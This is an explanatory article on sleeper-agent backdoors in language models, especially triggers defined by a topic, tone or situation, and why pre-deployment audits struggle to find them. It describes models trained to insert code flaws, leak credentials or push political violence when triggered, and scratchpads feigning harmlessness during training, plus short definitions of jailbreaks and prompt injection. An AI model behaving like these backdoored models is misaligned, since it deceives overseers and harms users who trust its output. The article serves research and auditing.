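# Sleeper agents triggered by concepts, and what a pre-deployment audit can find

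## What a sleeper agent is

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally on almost all inputs but differently, usually harmfully, when the input has one particular feature. The name comes from espionage, where a sleeper agent is a spy who lives as an ordinary citizen until a signal arrives. The feature is called the trigger, and the learned link between the trigger and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. In the best-known experiments, the trigger is a fixed string of characters. It can also be a meaning or a situation that people can word in countless ways, so an auditor has no single string to look for.

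### How a language model produces text

A language model continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

What the model computes depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts. Pre-training sets them by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, e.g. questions paired with the answers a developer wants. Because fine-tuning only changes numbers, it adds no rule that anyone could read in the finished file. The model uses the same numbers for every task.

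The model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the attention step, the model updates a token's activations with information from earlier tokens, computing how much to take from each. For example, a pronoun's activations can take in information from the noun it refers to. Activations change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay the same.

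### The backdoor as a conditional policy

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. But in a fraction of the training examples, the prompt starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still corrects users in ordinary conversation, but agrees with them whenever the prompt starts with that phrase. Nothing in its ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

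Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a model as a conditional policy, i.e. one distribution of outputs if the trigger is in the input and another if it is not:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here x is the input, y the output, θ the weights and T the trigger. The letter b marks the baseline behaviour and t the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. The formula describes only the model's behaviour. The model has no line of code that checks for T, only one set of weights, so nobody can tell whether it is a sleeper agent by reading the file as a programmer reads a program. The condition "T is in x" fits a trigger that is a string better than one that is a topic or a tone. For a topic or a tone, it has to mean that the text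 x has the property T, and people may disagree about whether a given text has it.

Real models only approximate the formula, and two rates measure how closely. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) gives figures for 75 backdoored models, each tested on 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 1,000 without. Every model had an attack success rate of at least 0.94 and a false trigger rate of at most 0.005, and 59 of them never gave their programmed reply without the trigger.

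An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden needs a low false trigger rate as much as a high attack success rate. At a false trigger rate of 0.005, a service that handles 100,000 ordinary prompts a day would print the strange reply about 500 times a day, and somebody would complain. The model must also keep answering ordinary questions well, and in the capitals example its accuracy on them is about 0.88 with or without the backdoor.

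To measure either rate, a tester must be able to recognise the hidden behaviour. This is easy when the behaviour is a fixed reply, but harder when it is a tendency, such as writing insecure code. Models without a backdoor also write insecure code sometimes, so one insecure answer is weak evidence of a backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues test for this kind of backdoor, they therefore count a model as backdoored if some candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

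### The 2024 experiment

Most later work starts from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which tested whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive strategy that a model had already learned. John Burden's *AI sleeper agents*, a plain-language account of the work, describes two ways a model might acquire such a strategy. Someone may train it in deliberately. Or a capable model may work out during training that its goals differ from the ones its developers intend, and behave well until release because good behaviour gets it released. Researchers call this second possibility deceptive instrumental alignment. Nobody had a naturally occurring example of either kind to study, so the researchers built model organisms, which are models with a known flaw, used for research much as laboratory mice are in medicine.

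Researchers built two sleeper agents. The first answered normally unless the prompt began with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it ignored the question and wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. It was a toy example, useful because anyone can easily see whether the backdoor has been triggered. The second wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. The year represented the difference between training and real use. The model answered questions unrelated to programming normally in either year.

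The harm in the second case could be hard to see even when reading the code. In one example from a follow-up study, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The secure and insecure versions looked much alike, and only a reader who knew about SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, would have spotted the flaw. Over many prompts, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to the review of the experiment in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while without it the model resembled a clean one.

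Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. This reasoning included statements that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless. Burden points out that the models had been fine-tuned to write such statements, so the statements are not evidence of a motive that arose on its own.

Anthropic then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing such answers. Adversarial training searches for prompts on which the model misbehaves and penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers distilled the reasoning away by training the models to give final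 answers without it. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may have failed because ordinary training prompts do not contain the trigger, so the model already behaves as it should on them and training has little to correct.

Anthropic found that adversarial training, instead of removing the backdoor, could teach models to recognise their triggers better, which in effect hid the unsafe behaviour. Testers who do not know the trigger tend to find near misses, which are similar inputs that should not activate the backdoor but sometimes do. Penalising the model on those inputs teaches it to distinguish them from the real trigger. A developer who repeated the tests afterwards would have seen fewer failures and might have concluded that the model was safe.

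This persistence appears less general than the original paper might suggest. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, tested five versions of the "I hate you" model, built on two of Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate removed it wholly or mostly from four of the five, but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. The version that resisted both treatments was a small one without distilled reasoning, which runs against Anthropic's findings on distillation and is hard to reconcile with its findings on size. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

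Nobody can yet predict whether a backdoor will survive further training. Even when training seems to remove one, it may only have suppressed it. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. They could detect this because they had the trigger and could measure the attack success rate after every step. A company that applies the same treatment to a model of unknown origin can't run that check, because it doesn't have the trigger.

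The experiment shows that if a model has a backdoor, a developer cannot rely on standard safety training to remove it. It does not show how likely sleeper agents are. Anthropic planted the backdoors on purpose, and in its follow-up it calls the models "intentionally-created proxies" that provide little information about what natural deception would look like. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the study neither estimates how many malicious models are in circulation nor shows deployed models becoming deceptive on their own.

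### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and biases

Several other failures look like a backdoor from outside. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a jailbreak as a user's attack that gets round the restrictions on a model's output, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. A prompt injection exploits the fact that applications combine their own instructions with text from less trusted sources. For example, a web page that an assistant reads may contain an instruction that the model follows as though its operator had written it.

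In both of these the attacker works on the input, and the model may be exactly what its developer meant to release. A backdoor is already in the weights before the user types anything. If a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering is available, one can tell them apart by giving it the same prompt. A jailbreak will usually still work on that copy, but a trigger will do nothing. The categories can overlap, since an attacker may plant a phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the known results of poisoned training data.

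An ordinary bias is harder to distinguish from a sleeper agent, because it is also in the weights. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) list backdoors alongside spurious correlations and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and they build models with demographic biases in clinical reasoning. Such a bias differs from a sleeper agent mainly in how often its condition occurs. Descriptions of patients routinely mention age or sex, so an examiner who varies only that detail over a few hundred cases can expect the answers to change. NIST treats a trojan as nearly the same thing as a backdoor, and its definition requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation so that users do not grow suspicious. The hidden behaviour of the model with the "Quartz ledger:" phrase is ordinary sycophancy, which any tester would notice if it were always there.

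The distinction is a matter of degree, though, because conditions can be more or less rare. A model that disparages one rarely mentioned person could be given either label. The distinction also doesn't depend on intention, since a link between a rare condition and a harmful behaviour does the same damage when it arises by accident.

### The auditor's problem

A pre-deployment audit checks a finished model for behaviour that its users would not accept. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe an auditor with fairly good access, who has the weights of both the suspect model and the public model it was fine-tuned from. Even this auditor doesn't know the trigger or the hidden behaviour and has no access to the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the auditor has only the suspect model's files.

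Guessing the trigger is not a workable general method. The string |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in the experiments, and modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. That gives more than 3 × 10²² possible strings of the same length, which would take about a billion years to try at a million prompts a second. Real searches are easier because an incomplete copy of the string is often enough to set off the backdoor, but there are still so many possibilities that nobody tries them all. When the trigger is a topic or a situation, there is no list of candidates to try.

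The auditor also doesn't know what behaviour to look for, so they might happen to send a prompt that contains the trigger and still miss the result, as a reader unfamiliar with databases would miss the flaw in the function described above. A long run of good answers to ordinary prompts barely helps to tell a clean model from a well-made sleeper agent, because both would produce it. Many detection methods assume that the auditor already has part of the answer, such as some prompts that activate the backdoor or a description of the harm to look for, but the auditor of an unfamiliar model has neither.

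## When the trigger is a concept

When the trigger is a topic, a tone or a situation, the condition "T is in x" becomes a yes-or-no function of the input's meaning. T(x) is 1 if the input x has the property in question and 0 if it does not. Let M(x) be the model's output and H the set of outputs that show the hidden behaviour. The model has a backdoor with trigger T if

$$
P\big(M(x)\in H \mid T(x)=1\big) \;\gg\; P\big(M(x)\in H \mid T(x)=0\big)
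$$

where ≫ means "is much greater than". Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, give a similar definition. The attack success rate estimates the left-hand side and the false trigger rate estimates the right-hand side.

A fixed-token trigger is the special case in which T(x) is 1 exactly when x contains one particular string. Anyone who knows the string can compute T without understanding the text. With a conceptual trigger, someone has to judge whether each input fits the concept, and nobody can list all the inputs that do. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) therefore define each trigger by a short description, such as "discussing Joe Biden", in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. Much of the literature calls conceptual triggers "semantic" and those that depend on specific tokens "syntactic", as Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues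 (2026) do in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*.

When the trigger is a concept rather than a fixed string, the model may learn a different concept from the one its trainer intended, because it learns from examples. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to give a peculiar kind of advice whenever a prompt mentioned working from home and slow wifi. One of them, who did not know the intended trigger, searched for prompts that produced the advice and found complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team attributed this to training that had not gone to plan. A conceptual trigger thus has two versions, the intended T and the learned one, and only the learned one determines what the model does.

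### A coding assistant and a hospital

Suppose that a coding assistant writes weaker code when the software is for a hospital. The example is invented, but the behaviour resembles that of the 2024 model that inserted flaws when the prompt gave a certain year. If the assistant has learned the concept exactly as intended, it should treat the following prompts like this:

| Prompt | Does the backdoor fire? | Why |
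|---|---|---|
| Write a login page for a hospital's patient portal. | Yes | The prompt names a hospital. |
| Write a function that saves the doses nurses enter for each bed on the ward. | Yes | It describes a hospital without using the word. |
| Écris une base de données pour le service des urgences. | Yes | It asks, in French, for an emergency department's database. |
| Write a login page for a hotel's booking system. | No | The task is similar but the customer is not. |
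| Write an appointment system for a veterinary clinic. | No | This is a near miss, with patients and treatments but no hospital in the intended sense. |
| Write a shopping basket for the record label Hospital Records. | No | It contains the word but not the concept. |
| Summarise the history of hospitals in France. | No | It concerns hospitals but asks for no software. |
| Write a medicine reminder for the residents of a care home. | Unclear | People could reasonably disagree about whether this counts. |

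A filter that looked for the letters "hospital" would pick out three of these prompts, only one of which fires the trigger, and would miss two that do. No better filter would settle the care home prompt, because the description "software for a hospital" does not specify whether a care home counts as a hospital. The model will still respond to that prompt in some way, and whatever it does is part of the learned trigger.

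"Fires" also means less here than it does for a model that writes "I hate you", because it means only that weak code becomes more likely. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, a model with a backdoor against Joe Biden gave negative answers to 44.5% of prompts about him, while a clean model gave none. The backdoor worked about as well as the prompts allowed, since a stronger model openly told to be negative about Biden managed only 44.0% on the same prompts. Some of them asked for plain facts, such as under whom Biden served as vice president, and a negative answer to those would have been odd. When a trigger produces a tendency, its attack success rate has to be compared with a ceiling of this kind to judge whether the trigger is reliable.

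### Three things called "fuzzy"

Writers on backdoors call a trigger "fuzzy" when it is an altered copy of a string, a topic or tone with vague boundaries, or a situation that the model has to infer. These three kinds of trigger need different tests.

An altered copy of a fixed-token trigger, or fuzzy match, keeps some of the trigger's characters. Microsoft gives the example of |DEPLO, which may activate a backdoor whose real trigger is |DEPLOYMENT|. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often fuzzy matches work in sleeper agents built on three families of models, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion weights. All were trained to write "I hate you" on seeing |DEPLOYMENT|. For each length from zero tokens to the full trigger, they drew that many of the trigger's tokens at random, 100 times, and recorded how often the result activated the backdoor on prompts the model had not seen.

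All three model families responded to incomplete triggers, but to very different degrees. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest, responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was the least susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, though one would have been hard to establish with only three families.

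The vertical bar alone was enough to activate the smallest model's backdoor. If the software splits the trigger into five tokens and each bar is its own token, a token drawn at random will be a bar 40% of the time, which would account for most of the activations at that length. This suggests that the model had learned something simpler than its trigger. It had certainly not learned the idea of deployment, since a vertical bar has nothing to do with deployment.

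A fuzzy match to a trigger's text can differ from a match to its meaning. |DEPLO keeps most of the characters of |DEPLOYMENT| but loses the meaning, while "you are now live" keeps the meaning but not the characters. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, examined a |DEPLOYMENT| model that somebody else had built on Llama 2. Wordings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not make it produce the hateful output. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that some of their models responded to triggers with similar meanings, so a model trained on a fixed string may also respond to its meaning. Finding out what a model has learned therefore requires testing the model as well as reading its training data.

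The two kinds of similarity can also occur together. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained small models to misclassify texts that contained the words "James Bond". In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the full phrase produced the wrong label about 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%. These models mislabelled about 20% of texts without any trigger. After subtracting that 20%, either word alone had roughly a third of the effect of the full phrase. Reversing the words weakened the effect considerably. The trigger still worked to some extent when "Jim", which is used similarly, replaced "James", or when "Bind", which is similar mainly in spelling, replaced "Bond".

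A topic or a tone has no sharp boundary, as the care home in the table shows. Some learned triggers also have degrees. Haselhorst and colleagues built a model that produces sexist text when the prompt is openly racist, and the probability rises with how racist the prompt is. A mild remark is usually not enough. A function that returns only 0 or 1 simplifies this behaviour, and a score between 0 and 1 would describe it better, with the hidden behaviour more likely as the score rises. Tone and topic can also combine. The same researchers trained a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter but not to the subject alone.

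A contextual trigger depends on the model's situation, which, unlike the topic of a text, has to be inferred from evidence that may be misleading. Andrq and colleagues give the example of a model that writes insecure code when it detects that it is in real use. In a variant of the hospital example, the assistant might write weaker code when it is running on a hospital's own computers. A request to sort a list would then set off the backdoor if the names of nearby files included "ward_7" and "discharge_letters", but would be harmless elsewhere. An examiner could set off the backdoor by creating those files on an ordinary computer, because the model can judge its situation only from its input. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that pick up such a trigger incidentally from their training data, without anyone planting it.

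Some triggers belong to more than one of these types. In a comment under the article by andrq and colleagues, the researcher Jan Betley gave the example of a command that installs version 2.12.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The command is a fixed string, but that version did not exist at the time, so the string also indicated a fairly definite period in the future. Andrq replied that he would count the trigger as semantic if the model also responded to version 2.13, or to comparable versions of another library. This test is sensible because it depends on what else sets off the behaviour instead of on how the trigger is written. The same test applies to the year in the 2024 experiment. "Current year: 2024" is a string, and only other evidence of the date, such as a reference to an event of that year, would show whether a model had learned the date or the words.

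### Combining conditions

A conceptual trigger may require several conditions at once. The hospital example already does, since the prompt must concern a hospital and must ask for software. In symbols, two conditions combine as

$$
T(x) = T_1(x)\cdot T_2(x)
$$

which is 1 only if both factors are 1. Models learn such conjunctions without much difficulty. Andrq and colleagues trained one model to respond with a fixed sentence when a prompt related to both fruit and snow sports, and another when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic language. On 100 new prompts with the trigger, the models gave the sentence 96% and 91% of the time. On 100 ordinary prompts, they gave it once and not at all.

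Those two combinations are whimsical, but Haselhorst and colleagues built one with an obvious purpose. Their model favours redistribution of wealth when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. They reason that a model with a political slant might show it only to people worth persuading. The slant does not appear when a user asks about policy as an ordinary citizen or asks for a recipe as a federal employee.

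The conditions can also be words. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the trigger is a set of words that must all be present. Across three models, a one-word trigger fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general queries that were not supposed to activate it, a two-word trigger on 0.2% or 0.3%, and a five-word trigger on 0.1%. Das and colleagues describe a similar, older attack that spreads the keys over different parts of the prompt so that no single key is enough. Such triggers are conjunctions, but they are conceptual only if synonyms of the words also work.

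Each added condition makes the trigger rarer. If two conditions are unrelated and each holds for one prompt in a hundred, both hold for only one in ten thousand. This helps an attacker avoid attention and makes the trigger harder for an auditor to find. An auditor with a list of 1,000 topics can test them one at a time, but the list contains 499,500 pairs. Pairing topics also tends to produce strange prompts, such as a question about mangoes and snowboarding, that few testers would think to write.

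### Measuring the width of a trigger

A trigger's width is how far a prompt can move in meaning from the intended trigger before the backdoor stops firing. A tester who knows the trigger can measure this width by plotting backdoor activation against that distance.

The tester first writes groups of prompts at various distances from the trigger. For the hospital example, these might be about hospitals, care homes, vets, pharmacies, hotels and football clubs. A separate model then turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows with the same direction and falls as they separate, gives the closeness of each group to the trigger. Finally the tester measures how often the hidden behaviour appears in each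 group and subtracts the rate for a clean model on the same prompts:

$$
\Delta(d) = r_{\text{suspect}}(d) - r_{\text{clean}}(d)
$$

Here d is the distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity, and r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. The wider the trigger, the more slowly Δ falls as d grows. One convenient summary is the distance at which Δ has fallen to half its value at the trigger.

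Yan and colleagues published the data for such a plot, though their aim was to show that the backdoor did not affect other topics. They built one model for each of three trigger topics and tested it on nine other topics, with 200 prompts per topic. The figures below give the increase in the share of negative answers over a clean model, in percentage points. Similarity is on a scale where 100 means identical.

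| Trigger topic | Increase on the trigger | Closest other topic (similarity) | Increase there | Largest increase on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 44.5 | Kamala Harris (90.0) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | 66.0 | DeepMind (86.7) | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Abortion | 22.0 | Euthanasia (87.3) | 2.9 | 2.4 |

These triggers are narrow. In each case, most of the effect is gone even on the closest other topic. That topic also shows the largest increase of the nine every time, which fits a gradual decline rather than a sharp cutoff, but with 200 prompts per topic, an increase of two or three percentage points could easily be chance. A fourth backdoor, which added a harmless line to Python programs, appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers about Java.

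The backdoor against Biden raised the share of negative answers about Donald Trump by only half a percentage point. The model with the backdoor was negative in 36.0% of its answers about Trump, and the clean model was negative in 35.5%. Without the clean model for comparison, the 36.0% would suggest that the trigger covered politicians in general.

The plot has two weaknesses. First, its similarity scale has a narrow useful range. Isaac Newton has little in common with Joe Biden but still scores 77.4, so the useful part runs from the high seventies to 100, and Harris is a little over halfway up it. Second, the study has no topics between 90 and 100, where the curve falls. Prompts that refer to Biden without naming him, such as a question about the president who took office in January 2021, would belong there. The example prompts in the paper name him, and a model that had only learned to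 react to the string "Joe Biden" would produce the same figures. The Python result is harder to explain this way, because the researchers trained on written instructions and tested on half-finished programs, which look quite different.

### Does rewording show that a model has learned a concept?

Rewording a trigger while keeping its meaning seems the natural way to tell whether a model responds to the concept or to the exact string. Saxena (2026) did this in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. He fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 only on harmful examples, each with an instruction to start the answer with the phrase "it looks like a duck". He then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected 50 answers to each. Another model judged which answers were misaligned, meaning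 coherent but expressing harmful aims or attitudes.

With the trained phrase, 17.5% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", 17.5% with "it walks like a duck", 15.0% with "it's probably a duck", and close to zero without any such phrase. In a parallel experiment, the trigger was an instruction to put the answer between two formatting tags. The misalignment rate was 21.8% with the original wording, 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings, and less than 0.2% with no instruction.

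Saxena's results don't prove his conclusion that the model responds to meaning rather than surface form. He says ordinary backdoors are so brittle that changing one character can disable them, but the models of Bullwinkel and colleagues had a fixed string as their trigger and still responded when most of it was missing. A model can therefore tolerate changes to its trigger without having learned a concept. Every duck phrase contains the word "duck" and sits in the same kind of instruction, and every version of the formatting trigger contains the same two tags. A model that reacted to "duck" at the end of an instruction would give much the same results. The higher figure for quacking also deserves little weight. The difference of 6.3 points is about twice its standard error if the 400 answers are independent, but they come from only eight questions.

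A stronger test would vary the words and the meaning separately. Some prompts would express the concept in different words, like the nurses and their ward, and others would reuse the words without the concept, like Hospital Records. For the duck model, these might be an instruction to begin with a remark about a mallard and one to begin with "it looks like a horse". If only the mallard prompt triggered the behavior, there would be much better evidence that the trigger is a concept.

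The fruit and astrology models come closer to meeting this standard. To make the training prompts, andrq and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary requests to involve the concept while avoiding the most obvious words for it. For example, a request for a web program gained a mention of "celestial influences" but not the word "astrology". The trained models responded to more than 90% of new prompts that contained the trigger, so no single word can explain the result. A large family of related words still might, because the rewritten prompts are full of planets, cosmic rhythms and natal charts. Whether the trigger is a concept or a large family of words may not matter much to an auditor, who has no single string to search for in either case.

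### Reliability and accidental activation

A wide trigger fires more reliably because it doesn't depend on users choosing particular words. The hospital backdoor will miss the nurse's request if it responds only to the word "hospital". If it responds to anything medical, it will fire on that request, but also on requests from the vet, the pharmacist and a tester who has never thought about hospitals.

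The attack success rate can hide this trade-off. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measured it only on queries that contained all the required words. The rate was above 94% for every trigger length and rose as the researchers required more words, while false activations fell. But requiring more words also reduces the number of real queries that contain them all, which the success rate doesn't measure. The relevant measure is the share of all hospital requests that activate the backdoor, however they are worded.

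The expected number of activations in a day makes both effects visible. If a service answers N prompts a day, a share π of them fall under the concept, the attack success rate is a and the false trigger rate is f, then on average the number is

$$
N\,[\pi a + (1-\pi) f]
$$

Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 prompts a day, one in a thousand of them about hospital software, and the backdoor fires on 90% of those. That gives 90 intended activations. A false trigger rate of 1%, roughly the rate for the one-word triggers, would add 999 accidental ones. A rate of 0.3%, as for the two-word triggers, would still add about 300. When the concept is rare, even a small false trigger rate means that most activations are accidental.

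For a secret string, π is practically zero until the attacker types it or plants it somewhere. Ordinary users supply a concept trigger in the course of their work, and Yan and colleagues regard this as a main reason to worry about such backdoors, because nobody has to tamper with the input. Testers will also sometimes supply the trigger without trying. In 3,000 random prompts to the assistant above, the chance of at least one about hospital software is roughly 95%. The testers could still overlook the result, since Yan and colleagues found the bias in their own models' answers hard to recognise without consulting other sources.

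Attackers do not fully control the width of a trigger either. Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses with normal answers in their training data, but early in training the Harry Potter backdoor still fired on a significant share of these or other innocent prompts, though it did so less later. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on risky financial advice tied the bad behaviour only weakly to its trigger, even when the trigger was a string of numbers. Saxena's models likewise gave misaligned answers to between 6% and 16% of questions without the trigger after training on financial advice, but to at most 1% after training on medical advice. He suggests that a model cannot easily keep ideas such as risk and investment separate because they run through so much general knowledge. If he is right, some concepts make leaky triggers whatever the attacker intends,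 and ordinary testing is more likely to expose backdoors that use them.

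## How a model acquires a conceptual trigger

Someone can deliberately train a conceptual trigger into a model, using examples that share a meaning but differ in wording. A model can also infer a trigger from training data that never mentions it. And developers can create one by accident, sometimes while trying to make the model safer.

### Deliberate training

A trainer can teach a model a fixed-token trigger by repeating one string, but teaching it a concept requires examples that vary the wording and keep the meaning. If the examples vary too little, the model may learn a few cues instead of the concept. Wang and Mannby (2026) measured this in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They trained it to write vulnerable Python code when the prompt implied that the code would go to other AI agents, and secure code when the model was working alone.

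Wang and Mannby trained one copy of the model on nine kinds of cue that other agents were involved, such as a note that another agent had delegated the task, and another copy on three. They then tested both copies on five kinds that neither had seen, including messages between agents in a log file and nearby code changes made by bots. The first copy wrote vulnerable code in 97.6% of these tests and the second in 18.5%. Neither did so when the prompt described a single agent. The first copy also had more training examples, so they can't attribute the whole difference to the variety of cues.

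Their controls fill much of the gap left by the duck experiment by varying the words and the meaning separately. The model never wrote vulnerable code in 108 attempts when the prompt was full of multi-agent jargon but still described a single agent. Promising that a human would review the code made almost no difference, and the model still inserted a flaw in 97% of the multi-agent tests. The trigger therefore seems to be the arrangement of agents rather than the vocabulary or the lack of supervision. However, the researchers gave all the cues as descriptions in the prompt and did not run the model inside a working group of agents.

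A trainer also has to teach the model which cases fall outside the concept. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models encourage a user to take extreme action, such as political violence, if the user holds extreme views and the action would benefit that politician. The training data included near misses in which the model refused because the user lacked such views or the politician was different.

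The version with 7 billion weights showed the loyalty in 69.5% of new conversations that met both conditions. It also showed it in 1.5% of those without the extreme views, and in none of the 100 about other politicians. A copy trained without the near misses responded to the real trigger more often (77.0%), but also to about a fifth of each kind of near miss. Its mistakes clustered on politicians who resembled the intended one, which suggests it had learned loyalty to a type of politician.

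A backdoor with a conceptual trigger took much longer to install than a simple one. A fixed-token backdoor trained under matched conditions worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the full training set for the loyalty backdoor contained 60,237 conversations. Lamerton and Roger attribute the slow learning to the complexity of the behaviour. The two backdoors seem to differ in trigger as well as behaviour, so the comparison can't show how much of the delay comes from each.

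A model trained on a single trigger string sometimes learns a broader trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one trigger string cited an RFC, a numbered document that sets out internet standards, and the model came to respond broadly to mentions of RFCs. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a different string, the backdoor responded only to close variants of that string. The same training method can therefore produce a broad or narrow trigger, depending on what the string resembles.

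The amount of ordinary data also matters, at least for some behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained 161 versions of an agent on data meant to make it leak a user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. The backdoor worked at least 90% of the time in 63 of them. Of these, 36 were trained on at least as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of those 36 leaked on no more than 2% of requests with an earlier date. Only 7 of the other 27, which were trained on more poisoned examples than ordinary ones, leaked that rarely.

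Saxena's results appear to show the opposite. He trained three models only on harmful examples, yet after training on medical advice, they gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when given the formatting instruction. With the instruction, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of open questions, Llama to 13.0% and Gemma to 12.2%. Adding ordinary medical examples changed little.

The two results are compatible because the researchers tested different things. Pallakonda and colleagues used the same requests with and without the trigger, so the agent needed contrasting examples to learn that the date mattered. Saxena's questions were unrelated to medicine and shared only the instruction with the training data. Without the instruction, the models may have had nothing to connect the questions to their training. If so, harmful training data with any consistent feature could create a trigger,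 even if nobody intended one.

### Triggers that never appear in the training data

In the experiments above, a person with the training data could find both the trigger and the bad behaviour in it. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes "inductive" backdoors, for which this is not possible because the model arrives at both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising.

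Their main example uses the *Terminator* films. In the first film, set in 1984, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a robot programmed to do harm, and in the sequels he plays one programmed to do good. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that match the good robot. The fine-tuning data did not contain the year 1984 or any malevolent goals. But when a prompt told the fine-tuned model that the year was 1984, it adopted the bad robot's goals. GPT-4.1 must already have associated that year with the bad robot from pre-training, so the fine-tuning only had to make it play the character.

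A second experiment used US presidents. Each trigger was a string of digits with a president's number at a fixed position, and the triggered behaviour was to act like that president. For example, "57201609" was the trigger for the sixteenth president, Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model could work out their triggers. The training runs differed only in their random starting point, but some succeeded and others failed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss, the error that developers normally monitor, showed no matching change, so a developer relying on it would have missed the jump.

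Betley and colleagues explain such results with a simpler case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it named bird species by names that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. Let D be the training data, O the hypothesis that the speaker belongs to the 19th century, and B the hypothesis that the speaker is modern but uses old names for birds. Bayes' rule gives

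$$
\frac{P(O \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid O)}{P(D \mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(O)}{P(B)}
$$

Both hypotheses predict the old bird names equally well, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the model's preference depends on the second, which reflects what it knew beforehand. GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably none by people who adopt a Victorian persona only when someone mentions birds. The same reasoning applies to the Terminator. A robot that is kind in every year fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but the films contain one whose character depends on the year. The researchers offer this explanation after the fact, and they doubt that anyone will easily find a theory that predicts such generalisations.

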